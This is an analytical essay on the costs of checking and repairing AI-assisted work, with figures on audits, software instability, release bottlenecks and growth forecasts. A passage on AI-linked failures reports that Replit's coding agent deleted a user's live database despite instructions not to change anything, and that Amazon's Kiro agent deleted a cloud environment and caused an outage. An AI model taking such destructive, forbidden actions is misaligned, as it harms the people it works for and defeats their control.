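A scribe's note takes less work to check than workslop, mostly because the editor already knows what it should say. A physician has just heard the conversation that the note describes, so checking it mostly means reading it. An employee who asks a chatbot for a market summary has no such knowledge and must look up every figure. Owners and staff of small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses interviewed for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) said AI drafts became useful once they could make them safe to send to a client. This took extra work, such as verifying claims and tracing their sources. When a draft didn't fit local conditions, they repaired it or, if that took too long, gave up on it.

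Sources are of little use to a checker who can't judge the text. The Dutch clinician knew from the sample's purpose that three weeks was the wrong advice. A receptionist with the same message and draft might have sent the draft. Having a lower-paid employee check a document therefore saves money only if that person would notice what is wrong or missing.

A correct document saves time only if someone needs it, as readers of clinical notes do. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders checked how well notes supported the diagnoses on the bill, and gave AI-drafted notes an average of 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written by hand. Better notes may leave billing staff with fewer queries to resolve. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that emergency departments finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted, which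 could help the ward staff who took over. Measuring only the time physicians spend on notes misses these benefits to later readers, just as measuring only the sender's time misses the extra work that workslop creates for recipients.

If AI cuts the time to write a weekly status report from 30 minutes to two, and 40 colleagues each spend a minute skimming it, the report takes 42 minutes of staff time a week instead of 70. If none of them ever acts on it, the company could save the remaining 42 minutes by dropping the report.

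## Errors that escape, and the audits that look for them

Someone has to put an error right when a customer, court or patient relies on the faulty work, but not when it sits in a report that nobody acts on. The average remediation cost per task is the probability of an extra failure multiplied by the cost of putting it right, as in the earlier calculation of net time saved.

### Why short trials miss expensive failures

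Suppose AI saves a company 20 minutes on each of 10,000 tasks a year, or about 3,300 hours in total. But one task in 5,000 leads to a serious failure that people working without AI would have avoided, such as a leak of customer records. Each failure takes 2,000 hours to deal with, which averages 2,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, per task. The company therefore loses an average of four minutes per task by using AI.

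A trial of 200 tasks has a 96% chance of containing no such failure, and would then show a saving of 20 minutes per task. If it contained one, it would show a loss of almost 10 hours per task. Neither result is close to the truth. The company's own records can also be misleading, because even at an average of two failures a year, about one year in seven will have none.

The break-even defect cost here is about 1,670 hours per failure, but that figure is little use to a manager who doesn't know that failures happen once in 5,000 tasks. Estimating a rate that low requires records of far more tasks than a trial can cover.

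### Speed and instability in DORA's surveys

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams about their releases for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses answers that nearly 5,000 technology professionals gave in June and July 2025. It compares their use of AI with two properties of their teams' software delivery. Throughput describes how quickly and how often changes reach users, including how fast a team recovers from a failed one. Instability combines two measures:

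- *Change fail rate* is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. A deployment puts new code into use.
- *Rework rate* is the share of deployments that nobody had planned and that happened because of an incident in production, meaning in the version people use.

To measure rework, DORA's survey asked what percentage of deployments in the past six months "were not planned but were performed to address a user-facing bug". Users have already encountered these bugs, so what DORA calls rework is remediation in the factory scheme. DORA added the measure in 2024, after its researchers came to see the change fail rate as a proxy for the amount of such work.

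In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. A year later, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still higher instability. TechTarget quotes DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, as calling the gains "not a huge improvement".

DORA found no evidence for one defence of this trade-off, that teams with AI can fix problems so quickly that instability no longer matters much. In its tests, instability was associated with worse products and more burnout, and greater use of AI did not weaken either relationship.

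The survey can't establish that AI caused the instability. Respondents estimated their own AI use and their teams' failures, and a team under pressure to release quickly may both use more AI and cause more failures. DORA's score for AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how much they trust it and how often they turn to it, so it doesn't separate AI-written changes from human ones. The survey also compares teams that work on very different programs. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey recommends following one application over time, because comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system can be misleading.

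Newer data from inside the development process are more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyses more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken branches sooner. CircleCI, which publishes the Confident Commit newsletter, sells the service that runs these tests. A failed test usually stops a change before it reaches users, so the recovery shows less rework but not necessarily fewer escaped defects. Production incidents per pull request rose steeply in the Faros data, which had no control group.

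### What the extra failures might cost

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) puts a price on instability in a worked example. A company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, and its change fail rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to repair, and each hour of downtime costs $100,000:

- Before: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000
- After: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

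The extra cost is $344,000 a year. About $120,000 of it would have arisen even at the old failure rate, because the company deploys more often.

In the same example, AI brings the company about $12 million a year in benefits, and downtime would have to cost around $3.5 million an hour to cancel them out. But every number in the example is an assumption, including the four hours. An outage that destroys data or exposes customers can also cost far more than the downtime itself.

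DORA also concludes that developers gain more time from AI than they lose to instability, because its survey found a larger effect on individual effectiveness than on instability. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the effects are in standard deviations, which are relative to each measure's own scale. A small rise in the failure rate could take up more hours than a large rise in how effective people feel would save. DORA would have to convert both effects into working time to compare them, and the survey didn't collect the data for that.

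### Failures traced to AI in software

Companies rarely publish enough detail about an outage to show whether AI wrote the faulty change. Three well-known cases differ in how clear AI's role is.

The clearest example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a project belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and promised to keep test and live databases separate. Lemkin restored the data. Nobody published how many hours the recovery and the new safeguards took.

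In the second case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes this account. It blamed misconfigured access rights and said that any tool or person could have done the same. Both accounts may be right, because the agent took the action and better access rules would have prevented it.

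The third concerns security. In 2025, Replit employee Matt Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 web applications built with Lovable, a competing AI tool. In 170 of them, or about 10%, outsiders could read data that should have been private, because the applications lacked proper access rules. Lovable argued that its customers were responsible for protecting their own data, but either way someone had to repair each exposed application.

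Palmer's count is the only one of the three with a denominator, but it lacks a comparison. To know whether AI added to the problem, we would need the same scan of applications that similar people had built without AI, though many of Lovable's customers couldn't have built one without it.

The same gap affects every list of AI-related outages. As AI writes more code, its share of failures will rise even if its code is safer than human code. Suppose AI writes 60% of a company's changes, humans write the other 40%, and each group causes half of the outages. An AI-written change is then a third less likely to cause an outage than a human one.

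DORA's survey gives only a rough idea of how often changes fail. About 38% of respondents reported a change fail rate above 16%, and about 47% reported a rework rate above 16%. Failures are evidently common, but the figures don't separate AI-written changes from human ones, and 90% of respondents used AI at work. A company could measure the failure rate for AI-written changes by recording who or what wrote each change before release and linking every incident to the change that caused it. It would also have to compare changes of similar size and risk.

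Preventing failures also costs money, even when none occur. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase in code changes led Spotify to review its quality controls. The company changed how it tests and monitors software and how it undoes faulty releases. Comparing outages before and after the increase would miss this spending, and if the new controls work, it would look as if AI had caused no harm and added no costs.

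### Invented citations in court

Errors in other kinds of work seldom leave a technical record, but published court decisions document some of them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found that someone had relied on material that AI had invented, most often citations to nonexistent cases. The database listed about 490 decisions in October 2025 and passed 1,000 the following spring.

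The database shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is, because it omits fabrications that an opponent caught before the hearing, that a judge ignored, or that nobody noticed. Courts in the United States alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, and nobody knows how many of the filings involve AI. The total may also be growing partly because judges have learned what to look for. The human baseline is less uncertain than in software, because lawyers misquoted cases before AI but very rarely made them up.

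Only a few of these decisions include a dollar figure for the damage. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 dispute in California, two law firms submitted a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the matter had found the brief persuasive until he tried to look up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 towards the costs the brief had caused. At $500 an hour, that equals about 62 hours of a lawyer's time. If AI saves five hours on a brief, one such order cancels the savings from about 12 briefs.

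Fines are a poorer guide to cost than this, because judges set them to punish and deter. They can be far higher or lower than the value of the time the opponent and the court lost.

### A refund and an airline ticket

Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department about a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the report was published in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations still held.

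Deloitte therefore paid for part of the failure by reducing the price of the report. But the refund doesn't measure the full cost of the errors, which includes the time Deloitte's staff spent on corrections, the time officials spent dealing with the matter, and Rudge's time, which neither side paid for.

The sum in the Air Canada case is exact but even less informative. In November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot was probably of an older type, since the conversation took place around the time ChatGPT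 appeared, but the tribunal made no exception for newer ones.

Moffatt pursued about C$650 for more than a year, when most people would have given up. If 50 customers were misled and only one took the airline to a tribunal and won, Air Canada would pay about C$800, and the other 49 would lose about C$32,000 in total.

### How many clean audits are enough

Companies can audit a random sample of finished work rather than wait for failures to become public. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, estimating the error rate is simple.

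If a share q of all items contains an error, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 300 items would all be clean only 5% of the time, so after 300 clean audits we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. After n clean audits, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

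An audit of 30 documents that finds no errors is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Ruling out a failure rate as high as one in 5,000 takes about 15,000 audits without a failure. Sampling can show that ordinary errors are uncommon, but it is nearly useless against rare, expensive ones.

A single error in the sample raises the requirement. The auditor then needs 473 items instead of 299 to support a rate below 1%, and 628 after two errors. The system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing:

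| True error rate | Chance that 300 audits are all clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |

This assumes that the auditor notices every error. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% takes about 375 audits that find no errors, instead of 300. Auditors must also choose the items at random, because users who pick their own examples tend to pick good ones.

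### The cost of an audit per item

If a thorough audit takes 20 minutes, 300 of them take 100 hours, or $4,000 at $40 an hour. The cost per item depends on how much work the result covers:

Audit cost per item = number of audits × cost of one audit ÷ number of items covered

Spread over 10,000 items, the audit costs 40 cents, or 36 seconds, per item. Over 1,000 items, it costs $4, or six minutes.

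The user who checked every draft for 10 minutes works at a company where an escaped defect takes 300 minutes to repair. If an audit shows that fewer than 1% of unchecked drafts are wrong, dropping the check saves 10 minutes per draft and adds an average of at most three minutes of later repairs. The time saved would cover the time spent on the audit after about 860 drafts, which would take a team that writes 200 drafts a year more than four years.

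The more time an escaped defect wastes, the longer the run of clean audits needed to justify ending checks. In an example from Lijo where an escaped defect wastes 600 minutes, checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate is below about 0.85%. Showing that the rate is that low takes 352 clean audits "on this kind of task".

That condition matters because a sample's results apply only to the work it came from. Auditing summaries of English contracts reveals little about summaries of German ones. A new model may make fewer errors overall but more on a particular form, and changing the instructions can also affect the results. A company that produces 500 items a month and switches models every quarter would spread the time for each audit over 1,500 items, which comes to four minutes per item. It could save time by running the new model on the inputs it has already audited and having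 auditors check only the answers that changed. This works for extracting figures from invoices but hardly for writing reports, where every new draft is different.

### Does verification become the main cost?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the main limit on growth will be people's capacity to check work and take responsibility for it. In the paper's model, automating a task gets cheaper as AI improves and computing costs fall, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. AI can then do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use much of it unchecked, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the damage. They also fear a shortage of competent checkers, because people learn to check work by doing the junior work that AI takes over.

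Checking takes up a larger share of AI-assisted work partly because the writing takes less time. If a document takes 60 minutes to write and 10 to check, checking is 14% of the work. When AI cuts the writing to five minutes, checking becomes 67%, although it still takes 10 minutes and the total has fallen from 70 minutes to 15. A large share therefore doesn't by itself indicate a problem. The hours spent on checking rise only if people check more items or take longer on each one.

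The more important claim is that verification stays expensive while production gets cheap. DORA makes a similar argument when it says that the cost of using AI models is approaching zero and that the real burden has shifted to "governance", which includes checking. Its own sample budget, for 500 technical staff, gives this little support:

| First-year cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $4.8 million | 57% |
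| Temporary loss of productivity | $3.3 million | 39% |
| Licences, usage and infrastructure | $0.3 million | 3% |

Checking falls under the temporary loss, along with learning the tools and adapting the release process, so it accounts for less than 39%. The loss lasts only three months, and DORA includes no direct cost for checking after that. If developers keep needing extra time to review code, the budget understates the cost of checking.

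The sample budget also allows only $330 per person a year for licences and usage. The company that doubled its pull requests spent $856 per developer on its main coding agent in one month. At that rate, the agent would cost about $5.1 million a year for 500 developers, more than any item in DORA's table. Production with current agents is still cheap compared with human labour.

Tests, links to sources and AI reviewers all reduce the time a person needs to verify work, although AI reviewers may miss the errors that matter most. When the same kind of task recurs thousands of times, an audit can replace most individual checks and take only seconds per item. The argument by Catalini and colleagues is strongest for varied, high-stakes work, where each item needs its own check and errors take years to appear.

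In several of the failures above, people skipped checks that would have taken little time. At two minutes per citation, checking the whole brief in the California case would have taken 54 minutes. A junior employee could have looked up Deloitte's references in a day or so. This fits the paper's point about incentives better than its point about scarce human time, and suggests that liability for errors may help more than additional checkers would.

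### Proofs that a computer can check

The effort needed to verify work has fallen most sharply in software. A machine-checked proof shows that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test shows only that the program worked on the inputs someone tried. A person or an AI system states the property in a formal language and writes a proof, and a separate, much simpler program checks each step. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, so an AI system can fail any number of times without using a reviewer's time.

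Writing machine-checked proofs about software used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude first had to repair bugs in some of the libraries. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

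This is strong evidence that verification doesn't have to stay tied to human hours. People still have to decide what to prove and understand how far the result extends. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size, and they don't show that the library computes what its users want.

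A proof that no order could receive the same discount twice would have ruled out the bug that the online shop's customers complained about. But someone would have had to think of that rule before the bug appeared. And if the marketing department had promised certain customers the same discount twice, the proof would have guaranteed the wrong behaviour.

Most office work can't be checked this way, because nobody can state in a formal language what makes it correct. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but deciding whether the case supports the argument takes legal judgement. No proof can show that a medical note includes everything important the patient said, or that a company should develop one brand rather than another. A chatbot's answer can match the written refund policy and still be wrong because the policy changed that morning. To check such work, someone has to know the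 facts or wait for the outcome, which may take years for a business recommendation.

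## Faster coding and the slower growth of finished software

Checking can delay work even when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the online shop's developers write 10 changes by hand in a 40-hour week, and a release manager, who has time for 12 changes a week, tests each one before it goes live. With coding agents, the developers write 30 changes in the same 40 hours, all of them correct. The shop releases 12 that week, and the other 18 join a queue. The team writes three times as many changes but releases only 20% more, even though none of them needed rework.

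Rework could also limit the developers to 12 changes. Suppose the manager could test any number of changes, but each draft took 80 minutes to write and another two hours to correct. The developers would then finish 12 changes in 40 hours, with 24 of those hours going to corrections. If testing were the bottleneck instead, they could write 12 changes in 16 hours and spend the other 24 on something else, such as helping with the tests.

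Apple's App Store may have become a bottleneck of this kind. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), small game studios say Apple's approval, which used to take a day or two, now sometimes takes weeks. One studio had five apps waiting for more than a week, though Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Apple reports an average review time of 1.5 days across 378,000 submissions a week. These accounts can both be true because Apple gives priority to updates of existing apps and takes longer to review some new ones. Another studio complained of mistaken rejections, which cause extra work as well as delay.

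### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues used public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools to measure how much extra code reaches users. Their sample of more than 100,000 developers covers people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. They compared these developers with matched developers from a year earlier on everything except work submitted by async agents, which was zero before adoption. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Two tools without AI served as a check. One of them, Docker, packages a program with everything it needs to run.

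| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three added up | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% | +4% |
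| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% | +12% |

The widely reported figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases come from the fifth column, which is the sum of the three before it. No group of developers went from using no AI to using all three tools during the study. Adding the effects assumes that agents help people who already have autocomplete as much as the separate estimates suggest. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because in its sample of projects, agents brought a lasting gain in speed only where developers hadn't used an AI code editor before.

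The sum for releases also has no figure for async agents, because the researchers couldn't separate an agent's contribution to a release from the developer's. Some of the async agents' contribution may already be in the figure for sync agents. The effect on releases varies by product, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for GitHub's sync agent.

These figures are all averages of individual percentage changes, so developers who did little before adoption have a lot of influence on them. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Sync agents raised the number of lines changed by about 13,000% among the tenth of developers who had changed the fewest, but made no clear difference to releases among the tenth who had released most often. Total releases therefore probably rose by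 a smaller percentage than the average.

The comparison with Docker supports the effect of agents on commits, since the 109% for agents is far more than the 23% for Docker. It gives much weaker support for an effect on releases, where the difference between 20% for sync agents and 12% for Docker could be due to chance. Docker's figures also resemble those for autocomplete, with a large rise in lines of code that mostly disappears by release. Demirer and colleagues point out that Docker may make developers more productive, but it doesn't write code. Some of the drop in the effect between lines and releases may therefore come from how the study measures activity, or from people adopting new tools when they start something new.

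### A model with a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which software passes through the six stages in the table. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, for example to decide which changes belong together, review them or prepare a release. If the previous stage delivers A times as much and this further effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

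[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ describes how strongly a stage depends on the one before. With θ = 0.75, small increases in code raise the next stage's output by about 0.75% for each 1% of added code.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. At σ = 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, just as extra engines don't produce more cars without extra car bodies. At σ = 1 or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, a team would use only about 2.5% less effort per unit of code.

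With these values, ρ is −3 and the formula becomes (0.75 ÷ A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Applying it once gives the effect on the next stage, and applying it five times gives the effect on releases:

| Code per developer | Output of the next stage | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | +43% | +8% |
| 5 times as much | +57% | +9% |
| 10 times as much | +59% | +9% |
| Unlimited | +59% | +9% |

Doubling the amount of code already brings most of the possible gain. How late in the process AI starts to help matters more. By the same formula, doubling the number of pull requests raises releases by 25%, because only two later stages remain to reduce the gain. Sync agents raised releases by 20%, which is above the model's maximum for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages, and expect the gap to narrow if AI takes over more of them.

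The 9% ceiling holds only if people keep spending the same effort on each later stage, so it isn't a forecast. A developer who saves three hours of writing code can spend them on testing instead. The researchers call the assumption of fixed effort a considerable simplification. They also estimated two parameters from five results for a single tool from 2022, and assumed that both are the same at every stage. They describe the exercise as suggestive evidence of how much AI and human effort depend on each other. Growth models with weak links apply the same reasoning to whole economies.

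### More apps, but no more use

A program can be released without anyone using it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline ended in early 2025 and a modest recovery followed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

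For Apple's app store, Google Play and Chrome extensions, the researchers added up how much use each month's new apps and extensions attracted in their first three months. They counted downloads for Google Play and Chrome, and ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use stayed roughly flat on Apple's and Google's app stores and fell for Chrome extensions, where it had already been falling.

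More recent figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower show the same pattern. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the number of new apps in Apple's store doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by 2%. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) puts the half-year total at about 560,000. But developers also released many new apps when they wrote them by hand, without AI. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the annual number fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% to nearly 600,000 in 2025, which implies almost 900,000 new apps in 2016.

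Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat use, and their data can't distinguish between them:

- *Low quality.* AI makes it cheap to publish an app, but someone still has to test it, polish it and find out what users want. Cheap publishing may also attract projects that were never likely to find many users.
- *Slow discovery.* The new apps may be as good as earlier ones, but people have limited time and find apps through a few search pages and recommendations. More apps then share the same attention.

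Records of what people do after installing an app could show whether the problem is discovery or quality. It is probably discovery if people who try a new app keep it as often as before, and probably quality if they delete it sooner.

The researchers also conclude that the new apps haven't given people a better choice of niche products, because a larger share of them fail to find even a small audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. This doesn't establish their conclusion, because the number of apps that find an audience can grow even as their share falls. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least 10 ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps rises by a third.

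### What the gap reveals about hidden costs

Demirer and colleagues didn't measure rework, so the gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases doesn't show how much time was lost to it. If a developer goes from 10 commits a week to 28 while releases rise by 30%, 13 commits would be enough for those releases at the old ratio. The other 15 could be repairs, finished work waiting for a release, or improvements that make each release bigger. Only the repairs would be rework. Rework can also narrow the gap, because a release that only fixes a bug counts as much as one with 50 new features.

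The release figure is a weekly count of how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks published a release. A developer who uses agents to contribute to more projects will therefore score higher even if none of those projects releases more often. The number of projects people worked on each week rose by 26% with sync agents, which could explain much of the 20% rise in releases. The release estimates also leave out anyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption, including nearly nine in ten agent users, so the study can't show whether AI helped these people release something.

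Commits may also have become smaller units of work. If an agent saves its work after every step, the same feature produces more commits. The researchers reply that the average number of lines per commit didn't fall. That only partly answers the objection, because they also note that agents tend to write wordier code, so a commit could be just as long but do less. Still, splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't seem to be a general habit, since pull requests got longer at the company that set out to double its output.

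The study provides the least evidence about software that companies build for themselves. It covers only public projects, and Microsoft's records show that in November 2025 about three-quarters of the people who used async agents used them only in private projects. If an accounts department builds a tool to match invoices, the tool won't appear in an app store, however much time it saves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) is about programs that people build for themselves instead of buying, and many of these don't appear in app stores either. Internal software doesn't have to compete for attention in a store, so more of it may get used. But it often has to work with older systems, and the paper cites a benchmark in which AI still had difficulty connecting and configuring business software.

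### A delay or a lasting limit

The effect on releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks that the study followed developers. If AI-assisted work only takes longer to reach a release, the gap between writing and releases should close. For example, if the shop's queue existed only because the release manager was still learning to test with AI, releases would catch up with writing once the manager could handle 30 changes a week. If the manager's capacity stayed at 12, the queue would grow by more than 900 changes a year until the developers wrote fewer changes or discarded some.

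Three kinds of evidence would therefore point to a delay:

- Releases by people who adopted agents in 2025 keep rising in the second year, even if their commits don't.
- Apps from 2025 gain more users after their first three months than older apps did at the same age.
- Most of the code that was waiting after 30 weeks eventually reaches users.

A lasting limit on finished software would cause releases to level off while the number of commits kept growing, and teams would abandon a rising share of finished changes. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the increase in commits did grow sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The GitHub data end in March 2026, so they can't show whether releases later rose too.

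Even a lasting limit may depend on how a company organises its work. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people to the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software. He expects AI to shorten approvals that don't require technical or institutional knowledge. Steps that do require such knowledge are harder to hand over. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a physicist supervising a coding agent spotted a physically invalid calculation that had passed the numerical tests, an error that an extra tester who knew no physics wouldn't have caught.

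A company could find out whether testing and release work limits its output by giving randomly chosen teams an extra person for that work, then comparing how much they release per person with how much other teams do.

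## From task savings to forecasts of economic growth

Economists use timed trials of AI to forecast growth for whole countries. They multiply the time AI saves on a task by the share of the economy's work to which AI might apply. If the trials miss later rework, the error carries over into the forecast.

Forecasters use two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it excludes growth that comes only from having more machines.

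### From a trial to a forecast

The argument rests on five assumptions.

Critics object that most trials don't measure the true saving because they stop timing before anyone reviews, repairs or reads the work. Others reply that the missing effects could increase the saving as well as reduce it. In Borg's experiment, developers who extended AI-assisted code were not clearly slower, and Noy and Zhang's graders preferred the texts written with ChatGPT. Few trials have followed the work long enough to settle the question.

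Forecasts based on trials assume that the saving holds outside them. Researchers tend to choose short tasks with a clear end, while much real work is long and depends on unwritten knowledge. AI slowed down METR's first group of developers on that kind of work. But trials can also understate the saving. People at work can choose when to use AI, and METR's second group kept some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most out of the trial.

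Growth forecasts based on task savings rely on saved time becoming output. But a developer who finishes early may wait for a reviewer or build something nobody uses. Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew far less than commits. The developer can also use the time productively by helping with testing or answering support questions. How the time gets used depends on managers, and trials don't measure it.

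Under Hulten's theorem, gains add up according to each task's share of costs. The objection is that slow steps can hold back fast ones, and the usual reply is that this matters little as long as the savings are small.

Forecasts of economic growth from AI assume that adoption reaches a certain level. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to improve very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Rework can also limit adoption, because a company that finds AI drafts slow to check may stop using AI for that task. Optimists reply that better tools will bring such companies back.

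### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the theorem in 1978. It states that when a task gets cheaper, the economy's TFP rises by the percentage cut in the task's cost multiplied by spending on the task as a share of total output. Suppose spending on customer support equals 2% of total output and AI makes it 25% cheaper. TFP then rises by 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%. The economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources and use the resources it saves for something else.

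Rework belongs in this sum as a negative entry. If the billing department accounts for 1% of spending, and correcting the refunds that AI got wrong makes its work 10% more expensive, TFP rises by only 0.4%. A forecast that counts only the tasks AI speeds up will miss this added expense.

The theorem is accurate for small changes in an efficient economy. For large changes, forecasters often add up logarithms, which can be very inaccurate when one step can't replace another. Suppose writing and checking each make up half the cost of a report, and every report needs both. If AI makes writing ten times cheaper, the logarithmic formula raises output per dollar 3.2-fold. But the cost of a report falls only from 100 to 55, so output per dollar rises 1.8-fold. Demirer's estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort suggests that software is closer to this example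 than to the logarithmic formula.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known cautious forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies four numbers to get the effect over ten years:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% | Ratings of which tasks AI can help with |
| Part of it where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
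| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | Two trials |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | about 53.5% | National data |

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the ten-year estimate to about 0.53%.

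The 27% is the average of a 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and a 14% gain in an early version of Brynjolfsson's study of support workers. The 14% is an increase in problems solved per hour, which equals a time saving of about 12%. Correcting this would lower the forecast slightly, to 0.64%.

The forecast is proportional to the average saving, so cutting the saving by a third cuts the forecast by a third, from 0.66% to 0.44%. Companies can partly protect themselves against large losses by no longer using AI where it takes more time than it saves. But they have to notice the loss first, which is difficult if the extra work falls on another department or a customer.

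### Recalculating the forecast with rework

The deductions from time savings that the evidence supports depend on what each trial already counted. In one Taobao trial, extra repeat contacts took up almost a fifth of the time AI saved. Brynjolfsson's measure of problems solved already allows for repeat contacts, so deducting them there would count them twice.

Noy and Zhang's experiment has a bigger gap because nobody had to check facts. In GDPval, experts needed 27% as long to review a piece of work as to do it themselves. At that rate, a text that takes 27 minutes to write would take about seven minutes to review. The measured time already includes roughly two minutes of editing, so review would add only five minutes. The saving would fall from 11 minutes to six, or 22% of the original time. The average of this and the 14% saving for support workers is 18%.

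The table shows how this and three other changes would affect the forecast. All four are illustrations, since each applies a result from one setting to the whole economy.

| Illustration | Average saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 27% | 0.66% |
| Writers review every AI draft properly | 18% | 0.44% |
| Recipients lose 37% of the time saved, as in Workday's survey | 17% | 0.42% |
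| Output rises a sixth as much as activity, as with commits and releases | 4.5% | 0.11% |
| AI saves as much as at the company that doubled its pull requests | 32% | 0.77% |

The deductions in rows two to four overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. If writers review their drafts properly, recipients have less to fix, and rework may be one reason releases lag behind commits. The fourth row is close to a worst case, because it treats every saved hour that doesn't lead to a release as worthless.

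The last row is for a newer tool. Developers at that company who used AI produced about 1.46 times as many pull requests, which implies they spent 32% less time on each one if they worked the same hours. The estimate is uncertain and leaves out reviewers' time, but it shows that better tools could offset a good part of the deductions.

### A more optimistic forecast from similar steps

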